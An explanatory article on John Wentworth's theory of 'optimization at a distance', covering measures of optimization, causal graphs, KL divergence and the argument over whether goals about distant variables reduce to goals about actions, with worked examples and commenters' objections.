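# Optimization at a distance through information channels

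## Optimization, causal graphs and information

Optimization at a distance means steering variables that are far away in space or time, so that the influence reaches them only through the parts of the world in between. For example, someone who writes a letter to arrange a meeting in another city next month acts directly only on paper and ink. The influence then passes through sorting offices, the reader's memory and a train timetable, and each can lose or garble some of it. In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher on the foundations of agency, proposed that this kind of steering is the best way to recognise an agent. His proposal belongs to the theory of agency, which studies what makes a physical system goal-directed. It uses mathematics from causal modelling, which describes how one variable affects another, and from information theory, which measures how much of a signal survives a noisy channel.

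### Steering into a small target

Most ways of arranging a heap of car parts do not give a car that drives. A working car is therefore a small target in a large space of possibilities, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, turned that observation into a measure. List the states in which the world could have ended up, and rank them by the preferences of the process under study. Then work out what share of them rank at least as high as the state that came about. The smaller the share, the stronger the optimization:

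$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{a random state ranks at least as high as the actual one})}$$

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the target. A process that hits a target chance would hit once in a million times has exerted about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), gives a one-bit example in which someone forces a switch to 1 when nobody knows whether it is at 0 or 1. The second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of disorder to go somewhere else, for instance into waste heat. But the person cares about the switch and not the heat, so by their preferences the world has become more ordered.

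The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline for what chance would have done, and both are hard to obtain. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on the first essay that any behaviour counts as the successful pursuit of something if there is no limit on the preferences one may ascribe. Yudkowsky replied that an ascribed preference has to predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Saying that a coin which always lands heads "wants to land heads" fails this test, because it predicts nothing that "it always lands heads" does not. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a tiny target is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, and a larger one can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. His objection seems right, and it counts against the measure as a gauge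 of cleverness. It is a much smaller problem for gauging how far the world has moved, which is what matters for steering over a distance.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several measures of optimization, defines the baseline as a default distribution over outcomes, which is what one expects if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. In the theory of optimization at a distance, the same object is called the *reference distribution* and describes how the variables would behave without the optimizer.

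Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without using preferences or chance. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from any point in a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley fits, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is dropped. So does a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess, because it reaches the same answer even if someone overwrites the guess while it runs. A building crew locked in with its materials and a blueprint also fits, because if someone pulls down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next morning. Billiard balls in motion don't fit, because nudging one by a few inches changes where they all come to rest.

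Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the end state was, while Flint looks at whether the system would still get there after a disturbance. Flint also does not divide the system into an optimizer and a thing being optimized, so the definition covers cases where no such division exists, such as a tree, which grows towards its full size although no part of it optimizes the rest. But the definition is very inclusive. Flint accepts that the ball in the valley is an optimizing system, if a weak one, and describes a scale that runs from it to a valley that also contains a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the bare ball, but the robot would lift the ball over it. The system with the robot is also what Flint calls retargetable, because a microscopic change to a few memory registers would send the ball to another destination, while no microscopic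 change to the bare valley would.

A distance is between two things, so steering over a distance requires the division between optimizer and target that Flint avoids. The theory therefore keeps the small target set, which both definitions share, and Yudkowsky's baseline. *Optimization* is pushing some part of the world into a small set of states it would otherwise be unlikely to reach. The *optimizer* is the part of the world whose outputs do the pushing, and the *target* is the variable it steers, or the region it steers that variable into.

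### Causal graphs, interventions and Markov chains

"Pushing" is a causal word, and it needs a causal notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the field goes back to the 1920s and above all to the American biologist Sewall Wright; a book of 2009 by the computer scientist Judea Pearl is among the works that have since shaped it most. Its basic object is the causal graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows ever leads back to where it began. Each variable depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) plus some noise of its own. The probability of a complete state of the world is then a product with one factor per variable:

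$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

An intervention, which Pearl writes $do(X = x)$, removes every arrow into $X$ from this graph, sets $X$ to $x$, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the formula, this deletes the factor for $X$ and substitutes $x$ for $X$ in the remaining factors.

Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value. In medical terms, as *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024) explains, the intervention concerns what would happen if everyone in a population received a treatment, whereas ordinary conditioning concerns the outcomes of those who in fact received it, and these may be quite different people. A small case in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) brings out how far apart the two can lie. A common cause $U$ fixes both $X$ and $Y$, and no arrow joins $X$ to $Y$. Let $U$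 be low air pressure, with probability 0.3, let $X$ be a low barometer reading and $Y$ a storm, and suppose that both follow the pressure perfectly. Someone who sees a low reading can be certain of a storm:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1) = 1$$

Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has cut the arrow from the pressure to the barometer, and the chance of a storm is what it always was:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) = P(U = 1) = 0.3$$

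An optimizer steers a target only if changing the optimizer's outputs, while leaving every other mechanism alone, changes the target's probabilities. A barometer, for example, predicts storms well but does not steer them, because changing its reading does not change the chance of a storm. The reference distribution comes from a similar intervention, slightly softer than $do$, such as replacing the optimizer's outputs with random ones and letting the rest of the graph run as before.

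The simplest graph in which influence has to travel is the Markov chain, a single row of variables

$$M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots \to M_n$$

in which each depends only on the one before it. Once the value of $M_5$ is known, the values of $M_0$ to $M_4$ add nothing to a prediction of $M_6$. The whole past acts on the future through the present link. The conditional probabilities $P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$ that connect two neighbours make up a *channel*. Few real systems are so tidy, but one can often gather the variables of a messier graph into *layers*, each of which blocks every path from the optimizer to whatever lies further out, and the layers then form a chain even though the single variables do not.

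A related notion, the *Markov blanket* of a variable, applies to any graph. It consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the values of these, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph. In the chain, the blanket of $M_3$ is just $M_2$ and $M_4$. The children's other parents are included because learning about a common effect can make its causes dependent. For example, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes are independent and that either can set off a burglar alarm. Once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, so the blanket of the burglary has to include the earthquake as well as the alarm. A blanket can also surround a group of variables, which makes it a natural candidate for the boundary between a thing and its surroundings.

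### Entropy, divergence, mutual information and capacity

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, and its first quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty in a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

If a marble is equally likely to lie in any of a box's eight slots, the entropy of its position is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the marble. If tilting the box leaves the marble in one of the two slots at the low end, each equally likely, the entropy drops to 1 bit. Unequal odds give less entropy than equal ones. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and a bit that is 0 three times out of four has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

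The fall from 3 bits to 1 looks like a good measure of what the tilt achieved, and for this box it is one. In general it fails, because entropy contains no reference to what was likely beforehand. The quantity that does is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between a distribution $P$ and a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the marble, $P$ puts probability 1/2 on each of two slots and $Q$ puts 1/8 on each of the eight, so the divergence is $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as the fall in entropy. If left alone, the biased bit would be 0 three times out of four. Forcing it to 0 gives a divergence of $\log_2 \tfrac43 = 0.415$ bits, and forcing it to 1 gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Entropy falls by 0.811 bits either way, so unlike the divergence, it doesn't reflect which result was more likely beforehand.

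The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance. *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories* (2014) interprets it statistically: the chance that $N$ independent draws from one distribution will look like draws from the other shrinks exponentially with $N$ times the divergence. If someone forces a fair bit to 0, for example, the divergence is 1 bit, and the chance that ten draws of the fair bit would all be 0 is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

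In the theory of optimization at a distance, the *bits of optimization* applied to a variable are the KL divergence of its distribution with the optimizer from its reference distribution. This agrees with Yudkowsky's measure when the optimizer confines the outcome to a target set and leaves the relative odds inside the set unchanged. The divergence is then $\log_2$ of one over the reference probability of that set. The new measure needs no preference ordering, so it avoids Hanson's difficulty, but it counts every departure from the reference distribution, including those that nobody would call steering. Suppose the marble would normally lie in the first slot with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01, and a hard shake makes all eight equally likely. The divergence is 2.83 bits, more than for the tilt, even though the shake spreads the probability out instead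 of concentrating it. Interpreting the number therefore also requires looking at where the probability moved.

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $X$ is known. The mutual information also equals the KL divergence of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ from the distribution they would have if they were independent. If a friend looks inside the untilted box and reports only whether the marble is in the left or the right half, the report carries 1 of the 3 bits. If the friend names the wrong half a quarter of the time, the report carries $1 - 0.811 = 0.189$ bits.

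*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that a channel allows, over all the ways of choosing its input:

$$C = \max_{P(x)} I(X;Y)$$

In the example of the unreliable friend, the input is the half that holds the marble. Making left and right equally likely maximizes the information per report, giving a capacity of 0.189 bits per report. Shannon proved that capacity is also the highest rate at which messages can be sent with as few errors as one likes, provided the sender can spread them over many uses of the channel. Sending one bit reliably therefore takes a little over five of the friend's reports on average.

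Capacity is a property of the channel, and mutual information also depends on how the channel is used. If the owner of the box always puts the marble in the left half, its position is never in doubt, so the mutual information between its position and the friend's reports is zero. Yet the owner has applied one bit of optimization compared with dropping the marble in at random. Divergence compares a world with the optimizer to one without it, while mutual information measures how two variables vary together within a single world. A theory of steering needs both, and they are easy to confuse.

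### The player and the agent inside the world

All of this assumes that we can identify the optimizer's outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two imaginary characters to show why that is harder than it looks. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can try to choose the presses that lead to the best result without thinking about himself, because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the classic theoretical model of a rational agent, has the same structure. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.

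Unlike someone playing a video game, Emmy is part of the environment she wants to change. She is made of the same kind of stuff, and no clear boundary separates her from it. Because she is smaller than the environment, she cannot hold a full model of it in her head. Her own decision is also a fact about the environment. A large enough environment may even contain another system with the same program and the same experiences, and then it is unclear whether her choice happens in one place or two.

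This problem also affects decision theory. An agent that compares its options by conditioning on each of them, and that already knows which one it will take, has to condition on events of probability zero, which means dividing by zero. The do-operator avoids this by setting the action directly, whatever its probability was. But it requires a causal graph, drawn from outside, in which one node is already marked as the action. For Alexei that node is the controller, but no node has been marked for Emmy, and there is no obvious place to put one.

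### A chain of noisy copies

The chain of bits below is a case in Alexei's style, with a clean output and nothing else to confuse matters. Its first variable, $M_0$, is the optimizer's output, and the optimizer sets it to 0. Each later layer copies the bit from the layer before it and makes a mistake one time in ten:

$$P(M_{i+1} = M_i) = 0.9, \qquad P(M_{i+1} \neq M_i) = 0.1$$

The mistakes are independent. The optimizer's target is $M_n$, a layer far down the chain, which it also wants to be 0. The layers could be a row of clerks, each copying an entry from the previous clerk's ledger, or a single unreliable memory cell at successive hours. The mathematics is the same whether the layers are separated in space or in time. The optimizer acts only once, at the start, and can't observe or correct the later layers.

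In the reference distribution, a fair coin sets $M_0$. Every later layer is then fair too, because copying a fair bit gives 0 with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. No arrow leads into $M_0$, so, unlike with the barometer, seeing that the first bit is 0 and setting it to 0 lead to the same predictions about the rest of the chain. At $M_0$ the optimizer has applied $\log_2 (1/0.5) = 1$ bit of optimization. The copying works the same way whether the optimizer or the coin set the first bit. Wentworth's theorem, which states that bits of optimization can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, relies on this condition.

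## Distance and the optimization of distant variables

In the chain of noisy copies, the optimizer is a single variable, and the layers between it and its target are numbered. A person or a bacterium has no such clear boundary, and the world around it isn't divided into numbered layers. Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (May 2022), an essay in the series *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, starts from this case and builds its definition in four steps.

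Start with a causal graph of the whole world, agent included. Then cut the graph in two, with the agent on one side and its environment on the other. Wentworth calls the arrows that cross the cut into the agent its observations, and those that cross it outwards its actions. Beyond the cut, look for layers that separate the agent from everything further out. Finally, pick a target on the far side of many such layers:

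$$A \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots \to M_n \to X$$

Here $A$ stands for the actions, $X$ for the target and each $M_i$ for a layer, and these variables form a Markov chain. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers lie between them. Wentworth proposes considering only agents that steer something far from themselves in this sense.

He wanted the definition to solve three problems with using only the cut. Air molecules bump into a person's hair all day, and nobody would call those collisions actions or observations. People also move the boundary, as drivers do when they identify with the car. And one can draw a cut around anything, including a rock, and call what is inside an agent.

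### The rock that does what it does

Suppose someone does draw the cut around a rock. Its "actions" are then whatever passes from the rock to its surroundings, such as its weight on the soil and the sunlight it reflects. If anyone objects that a rock isn't optimizing anything, there is an answer ready: it is optimizing its actions. The rock "wants" to do what it in fact does. Written out, with $a^*$ for the rock's actual behaviour, its supposed preferences are

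$$u(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the rock gets the highest possible score. This is Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's measure in its purest form. Yudkowsky's remedy was a test of the ascribed preferences, whereas Wentworth restricts where the target may be. A system earns no credit for its own outputs, only for what those outputs do to something many layers away.

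A commenter, Bird Concept, thought that this missed the real reason a rock is not an optimizer. A messy room is sometimes cleaner after a person has been in it, and a bowl of sweets is soon empty if a child is left with it. Both changes would have been very unlikely without the person or the child, whereas a room with a rock in the corner changes much as it would have anyway. Wentworth replied that this was exactly his intuition. If the bowl would otherwise have been empty by evening one time in a hundred, and the child always empties it, the child has applied $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of optimization, while the rock has applied roughly none to the room.

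Restricting targets to distant variables rules out the rock as a trivial optimizer only when combined with a reference distribution, which the May 2022 essay leaves implicit. With distance alone, one could still say that the rock "wants" the far side of the room to look the way it does. That claim fails because the far side would have looked the same without the rock. Wentworth also acknowledged that he had not shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. He had only answered one objection, that dynamic programming can convert any goal about a distant variable into an equivalent goal about nearby actions.

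Another commenter, aysja, described a rock that is harder to dismiss. In this example, a person presses different buttons depending on the rock's internal state. Changing that state would change which buttons the person presses, and therefore whatever the buttons control, however far away. By the test of intervention, the rock's state influences distant variables. But the person, not the rock, is plainly doing the optimizing, and drawing a boundary around both looks odd too. Wentworth answered that he was laying groundwork and stating necessary conditions, not trying to say which boundaries are the natural ones. He named robustness to changes in the environment as a further condition that the essay leaves out.

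### Why time counts as distance

Someone planning a party acts today to influence an event next month, probably somewhere else. Wentworth suggests using snapshots of the entire world at each moment in between as the layers. Snapshots qualify because today's phone call can affect the party only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the day after, and so on. The invitation therefore has to persist in a guest's memory or diary until the party.

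The same holds in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward can be far away from the learner, though people don't usually think of it that way. If a program learns chess and is rewarded only for winning, its first move affects the reward through every later position on the board. If both players look only at the current position, each position is a layer, so the opening move and the reward may be eighty layers apart even though the board stays in one place.

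In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), released a week after the essay, Wentworth told the host, Daniel Filan, how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. If the concentration starts to fall, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to gather a trayful of bacteria around a sugar cube. To aysja, this behaviour seemed agent-like but local, because the chemicals the bacterium follows are at its surface, which would make it an exception to optimization at a distance. Wentworth replied that most agent-like things that persist, including humans and bacteria, are optimizing their own future state, which is far away from the decision they are making now.

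The reply lets the bacterium count as an optimizer, but it also makes the rock harder to exclude. A third commenter, ryan_b, half remembered a story about a lecture in which John von Neumann pointed out that if success in evolution meant passing one's information into the future, atoms would be champions, because most of them are so stable. On that view, a rock optimizes for still being a rock later. The measure seems to give the same result. If the rock's minerals were arranged at random, hardly any arrangement would be a rock tomorrow, so the actual rock applies a great many bits to its own future. Wentworth had granted, in his answer to Bird Concept, that a rock is arguably optimizing itself, but called this uninteresting because nothing outside the rock is affected. It is hard to exclude the rock for that reason while counting a bacterium's future state as a distant target, because the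 rock's future state is also distant in time. Something other than distance has to separate the two.

### Many small actions in step

Wentworth pictures optimization at a distance as a satellite dish or a phased array. A phased array is a large number of small antennas spread over an area, with a single controller that times them so that their waves add up to one strong wave that travels a long way. If 100 equal antennas transmit in step, the amplitudes add, and the power in the chosen direction is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ times that of a single antenna. If each transmits at a random moment in the cycle, the waves partly cancel, and the average power is only 100 times that of a single antenna.

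An agent's actions are like the antennas, spread over space and time. The host of the party sends invitations, books a room and orders food. None of these does much alone, and they would be useless if each were for a different evening. Because they are all for the same date, they bring a few dozen people and their dinner to the same place at the same hour, which uncoordinated actions would almost never do.

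The commenter tailcalled objected that the picture contains no long loops, in which the agent and the environment repeatedly act on each other. Tailcalled considers handling these loops well one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth agreed that agent models need such loops and said that the picture extends easily to an array that both transmits and receives.

He is right that loops pose no difficulty for the graph itself. A causal graph may not contain cycles, but one can give the agent a separate variable for each moment:

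$$A_1 \to E_1 \to A_2 \to E_2 \to A_3 \to \dots$$

where $E_t$ is the state of the environment after action $A_t$. The loop also changes what "far from the agent" can mean. Hosts usually attend their own parties. If the agent is the host over the whole month, one part of the agent is standing next to the target, moving chairs. Then the party is close to the agent and far only from the early decisions. Wentworth's reply about bacteria already measures distance from the "current decision", and that seems the better reading throughout: distance separates a decision from an outcome. A system that corrects its course all the way to the target then makes some decisions at a long distance and others at a short one.

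### How far is far?

In a discussion with Filan, Wentworth described the layers as nested Markov blankets. In a universe like ours, where nothing travels faster than light, one can picture them as nested spheres in four-dimensional space-time, although they can have any shape as long as the inside affects the outside only through the blanket. Filan objected that one can pack concentric spheres tightly or loosely, so there seems to be no difference between three units of distance and ten. Wentworth agreed. His theorem about information over long distances describes the limit as the number of layers goes to infinity, and does not assign a number to distance.

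The row of clerks who miscopy one bit in ten makes the point concrete. Between the optimizer's entry $M_0$ and the entry $M_4$ there are four copying steps, and if $M_0$ is 0, the chance that $M_4$ is also 0 is 0.705. Now suppose that a record of the office lists only every second clerk. The entries $M_0 \to M_2 \to M_4$ still form a chain, this time with two steps, each with an error rate of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Or suppose that every clerk first copies the bit onto scrap paper and then from the paper into the ledger, with an error rate of 5.3% at each stage. That makes eight steps. The chance that $M_4$ is 0 remains 0.705 in every version:

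$$0.82^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.705$$

Redrawing the layers therefore changes how far away the target is and leaves untouched how much influence gets there.

Someone who sees a star ten light years away seems to receive information over that distance in one hop. If they look at a century-old photograph of the star instead, the information has crossed ten light years and a hundred years in what seem to be two hops. A graph with a single arrow from star to eye would put them next to each other. But the graph could also have a layer for every kilometre of the way, since something could have absorbed or scattered the light anywhere, and one for every moment while the photograph existed, since it could have faded or burned. The journey feels like a single hop because each step preserves the information almost perfectly and in the same form.

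This freedom weakens the argument that a rock does not optimize at a distance. A rock set down on soft ground makes a dent. With a thousand snapshots a second, the dent one second later is a thousand layers away, and it would be very unlikely without the rock. So if "far" only means "many layers away", the rock optimizes at a distance. Letting the number of layers grow without limit doesn't fully fix this, because infinitely many nested spheres, with radii of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 of a metre and so on, fit within one metre. Allowing only finitely many variables in each region would rule this out, but whether the rock optimizes at a distance would then depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. The modeller's choices don't affect which changes to the optimizer's outputs alter a given target, or by how much. The definition is safest if it relies on those effects and treats "many layers"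 as a rough guide to where influence is likely to fade.

The information that arrives far away also depends on direction. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone indoors. Layers drawn along the first beam carry the cartoon, layers drawn along the second carry the heart rates, and neither signal arrives elsewhere. Wentworth accepted this and mentioned versions of his theory that look for information shared by many parts of the world instead of using nested layers. His essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* develops that approach, which removes the need for a different summary between each pair of variables. The dependence on direction is less of a problem for steering, because choosing a target also settles the direction. The commenter Leon Lang raised the case of a laser with no obvious target,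 which carries the text of the Bible into space and never hits anything. He was inclined to count it as optimization, since the beam steers its own distant future. It qualifies by the measure in bits, because such a pattern of light would almost never arise by chance.

### Adam Shimi's suggestion and his criticism

Wentworth credits Adam Shimi, a researcher on goal-directedness, with suggesting to him a couple of years earlier that "optimization far away" might matter. The suggestion probably grew out of Shimi's essay *Locality of goals* (2020), which sorts goals by how far from a system one has to look to check whether it has achieved them. The goal "my sensor reads 23" is as local as a goal can be. Keeping a room at 23 °C is a little less local, and ending all deaths from cancer is far less so. Shimi suggested taking a causal graph and finding the smallest ball around the system that contains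 everything needed to evaluate the goal. The larger the radius, the less local the goal. If the graph includes time, the radius also reflects foresight, so a robot that simply twitches has a more local goal than one that aims to twitch as much as possible over the next second, the next two seconds, or the whole future.

*Locality of goals* takes its intuition from distributed computing, where locality measures how many rounds of communication a network of computers needs to solve a problem. Rounds are easy to count because the network's design fixes them. The physical world has no such rounds, and a commenter on the post doubted that one could define the distance in general. Keeping a room above 23 degrees stops being a local goal if someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it in four and sends each piece to a different galaxy. The same commenter pointed out that caring about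 an entire galaxy and caring about one vase on its far side would get the same distance. Wentworth's layers have a similar weakness, since they too depend on how the world is arranged. But they track the route of influence, which matters more for steering than the place where one would look for the result.

Shimi liked the 2022 essay but thought it assumed away one of the main difficulties. He wrote that the real problem is telling something that behaves like a chimpanzee, about which we have little data and less understanding, from an agent working towards our destruction, rather than telling a rock from a human being. An incompetent agent's behaviour can look like no agency at all unless one already knows how the agent works inside.

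Wentworth's definition is vulnerable to this problem because it judges a system by its effect on the target. If a host plans a party for weeks but sends every invitation to a wrong address, the party never happens, and the evening goes much as it would have without any planning. The host has applied close to zero bits of optimization to the party, about as many as a rock would. An observer could find the host's influence on the strangers who received the invitations, but only by knowing to look there. The definition does not supply that knowledge, and in Shimi's example of a poorly understood creature, nobody has it.

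## Goals about distant outcomes and goals about one's own actions

When Adam Shimi first suggested to Wentworth that optimization far away might matter, Wentworth had a counterargument based on dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem with many steps by working backwards from the last one. If the argument succeeded, every goal about a distant outcome could be restated as a goal about one's own actions, so requiring a distant target would not rule out any goals.

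### Carrying a goal back to the actions

The argument starts with an agent that cares about a distant variable $X$. A utility function $u$ gives each state of $X$ a number, with higher numbers for states the agent likes better, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. It cannot touch $X$ directly, but each action makes some states of $X$ more likely and others less. Anyone who knows these probabilities can therefore score the actions themselves, giving each one the average utility it leads to:

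$$u'(a) = E[u(X) \mid do(A = a)] = \sum_x P(x \mid do(A = a))\, u(x)$$

An agent that cared only about its own actions, and valued them by $u'$, would make the same choices as the agent that cares about $X$. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them choose, so the distant goal seems to add nothing to the description of the agent's behavior.

Dynamic programming does this calculation one layer at a time. In the row of clerks who miscopy one bit in ten, if a 0 in the entry $M_2$ is worth 1 and a 1 is worth nothing, then a 0 in $M_1$ is worth 0.9 and a 1 is worth 0.1. Another layer back, a 0 in $M_0$ is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and a 1 is worth 0.18. Whoever writes $M_0$ can then choose the bit with the higher value without considering $M_2$.

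All of these steps are correct, and Wentworth accepts them in his 2022 essay. He replies that every goal about $X$ has an equivalent goal about actions, but a goal about actions need not have an equivalent goal about $X$. Nearly any system fits some goal about its own actions, so requiring a distant goal is useful if it rules out many of those goals. Wentworth doesn't calculate how many it rules out, but a small case shows how to do so.

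### Three bits and their parity

In this invented example, an operator sets three switches, each to 0 or 1, which gives eight possible actions. The wiring to a distant lamp, $X$, transmits only the switches' parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The lamp is off if the number is even and on if it is odd.

A utility function over the actions has eight free values, one for each setting of the switches. A utility function over the lamp has two. Carried back to the switches, it gives

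$$u'(000) = u'(011) = u'(101) = u'(110) = u(\text{off})$$
$$u'(001) = u'(010) = u'(100) = u'(111) = u(\text{on})$$

Suppose the operator prefers the setting 011 to all others and is indifferent among the rest. No goal about the lamp can reproduce this preference, because 000 leaves the lamp in the same state as 011. Utilities over the switches allow $2^8 - 1 = 255$ possible sets of best settings, since any non-empty group of settings could be tied for best. Utilities over the lamp allow three: the four even settings, the four odd ones, or all eight.

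Shimi remembered having an intuition of this kind in his original discussion with Wentworth. It seemed to him that there were more ways to optimize something nearby than to optimize one specific part of what is far away.

The general rule comes from writing the channel as a matrix $K$, with a row for each action and a column for each state of $X$. Each entry is the probability of that state given that action, so the carried-back utility is

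$$u' = K u$$

The number of free values in $u'$ is the *rank* of $K$, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The lamp's matrix has eight rows but only two different ones, so its rank is 2. For a chain of layers, $K$ is the product of the matrices of the steps, and the rank of a product is never higher than the lowest rank among its factors. A single layer with only two states therefore leaves at most two free values, even if $X$ has a million states. One of the free values never affects choices, because adding the same amount to the utility of every state of $X$ changes no choice.

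By the same rule, Wentworth's reply fails if a display that shows all three switches replaces the lamp. The matrix then has rank 8, so every goal about the switches is also a goal about the display. The reply can still fail when the channel is noisy. If a row of clerks copies the three bits in turn, each clerk miscopying each bit one time in ten, the rank is still 8 after any finite number of copies.

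Noise does change how large the differences in utility at the far end must be. Each time a bit is copied, the difference in value between 0 and 1 shrinks by a factor of 0.8. After twenty copies, a difference of 1 between two settings of a switch requires a difference of about 87 between the two states of the final entry. A preference for even settings over odd ones weakens faster, because an error in any one of the three bits flips the parity. Producing a difference of 1 at the switches would then require a difference of about 650,000 at the far end. Rank alone therefore understates the effect of distance. If utilities had to stay within a fixed range, most preferences about the switches would become too weak to matter long before distance made them impossible.

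### What a choice can reveal

An operator who chooses 011 may want the lamp at the other end of the wires to be off, or may simply like that setting. The operator may also be indifferent, since every action is optimal if $u$ is constant. Observing one action therefore never proves that the operator has a distant goal.

More observations help a little. If the operator picks an even setting ten times in a row, chance is a poor explanation, since a random chooser would do this with probability 1 in 1,024. If the operator also uses all four even settings, they seem indifferent between actions with the same distant effect, as we would expect if their goal were about the lamp. But they might still like even settings for their own sake. A lack of variety doesn't rule out a goal about the lamp either, because an operator who wants the lamp off may always choose 000 to save effort.

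Changing the channel is a better test. Suppose an electrician rewires the lamp so that even settings turn it on, and tells the operator. Someone who wants the lamp off will switch to odd settings, while someone who likes even settings will keep using them. In matrix notation, a distant goal keeps $u$ fixed and lets $u'$ change with $K$, whereas a goal about actions keeps $u'$ fixed. The test works only if the operator knows about the new wiring, because otherwise someone who wants the lamp off would also keep using even settings.

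We can still describe the operator by preferences about switches, as liking even settings under the old wiring and odd ones under the new. But this description needs a separate table of eight values for each wiring, so ten wirings require 80 values, while preferences about the lamp require two.

Wentworth made a similar point in a comment under his *Request for Distillation Coherence of Distributed Decisions*. He expected that with only one decision, almost any choice would fit some goal about $X$, but that this would no longer hold with many decisions, each based on different information. He had not yet found an example to prove it. The operator is one if they know the wiring and choose 000 under both versions. The lamp then ends up off in one case and on in the other, although the operator could have produced either state both times, so only indifference about the lamp fits both choices.

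*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests by intervention, but on a system's internals. These tests are meant to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. The wiring test can't make this distinction, because an operator who follows a memorized table of settings for each wiring would pass it.

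### A measuring stick for utility

Retreating to ever larger tables raises Hanson's objection again, that any behaviour, even a rock's, maximizes something if we can choose the preferences afterwards. Wentworth also answers this objection with coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from the requirement that an agent's choices be consistent with one another.

In his example, someone pays a dollar to swap a pepperoni pizza for mushroom, another to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with the original pizza and three dollars less. One can still invent a utility function that this person maximizes, such as one that values a long history of swaps or doesn't treat having less money as worse. But if more money is better, no utility function over toppings fits these choices. The claim that someone maximizes utility is therefore informative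 only if it specifies what the utility is about and what measures it.

One can notice the circle without any money changing hands, as a commenter objected, but free swaps could also mean that the person doesn't care about toppings. Paying rules this out, because nobody who is indifferent between two pizzas and wants to keep their money would pay to exchange them. Payment therefore excludes the constant utility function, which no single choice of switches could do for the lamp. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* likewise attributes the problem with the rock to its lack of an obvious utility scale.

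Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* gives two properties that make money suitable: more of it is always better, and amounts add up across decisions. The "measuring stick" problem is how to recognise such a resource when nobody has labelled it. Someone given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics would need a program that finds the resources in it without assuming that the world contains agents. Wentworth expects things like energy to qualify in our world, since they are useful for many goals and a system that wastes them will steer less. He calls this an intuitive argument rather than a mathematical one. Another commenter pointed out that a resource in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off, so the definition may have to mention whose resource it is, which requires defining the agent.

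Wentworth proposes that only a small summary of an agent's actions affects a distant target, and that the components of this summary are, roughly, the resources. In his example of a company, a cashier in upstate New York needs to know almost nothing about station 13 on an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends ten cents more on each item, the cashier has to charge about ten cents more, and if the line makes 10,000 fewer items, the shops have to sell 10,000 fewer. Dollars and items connect the two sets of decisions, and both can be summed.

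Wentworth described this as "still just an intuitive story". A commenter asked how a resource could be something that survives over a distance when people use resources up, and Wentworth shared most of the confusion. He thought that a summary had to meet some further condition to count as a resource, related to who controls it and whether it adds up. The measuring-stick problem therefore remains open, but the requirement behind it does not depend on solving it, because one can specify what a utility function is about without a resource to measure it by.

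### The promised proof

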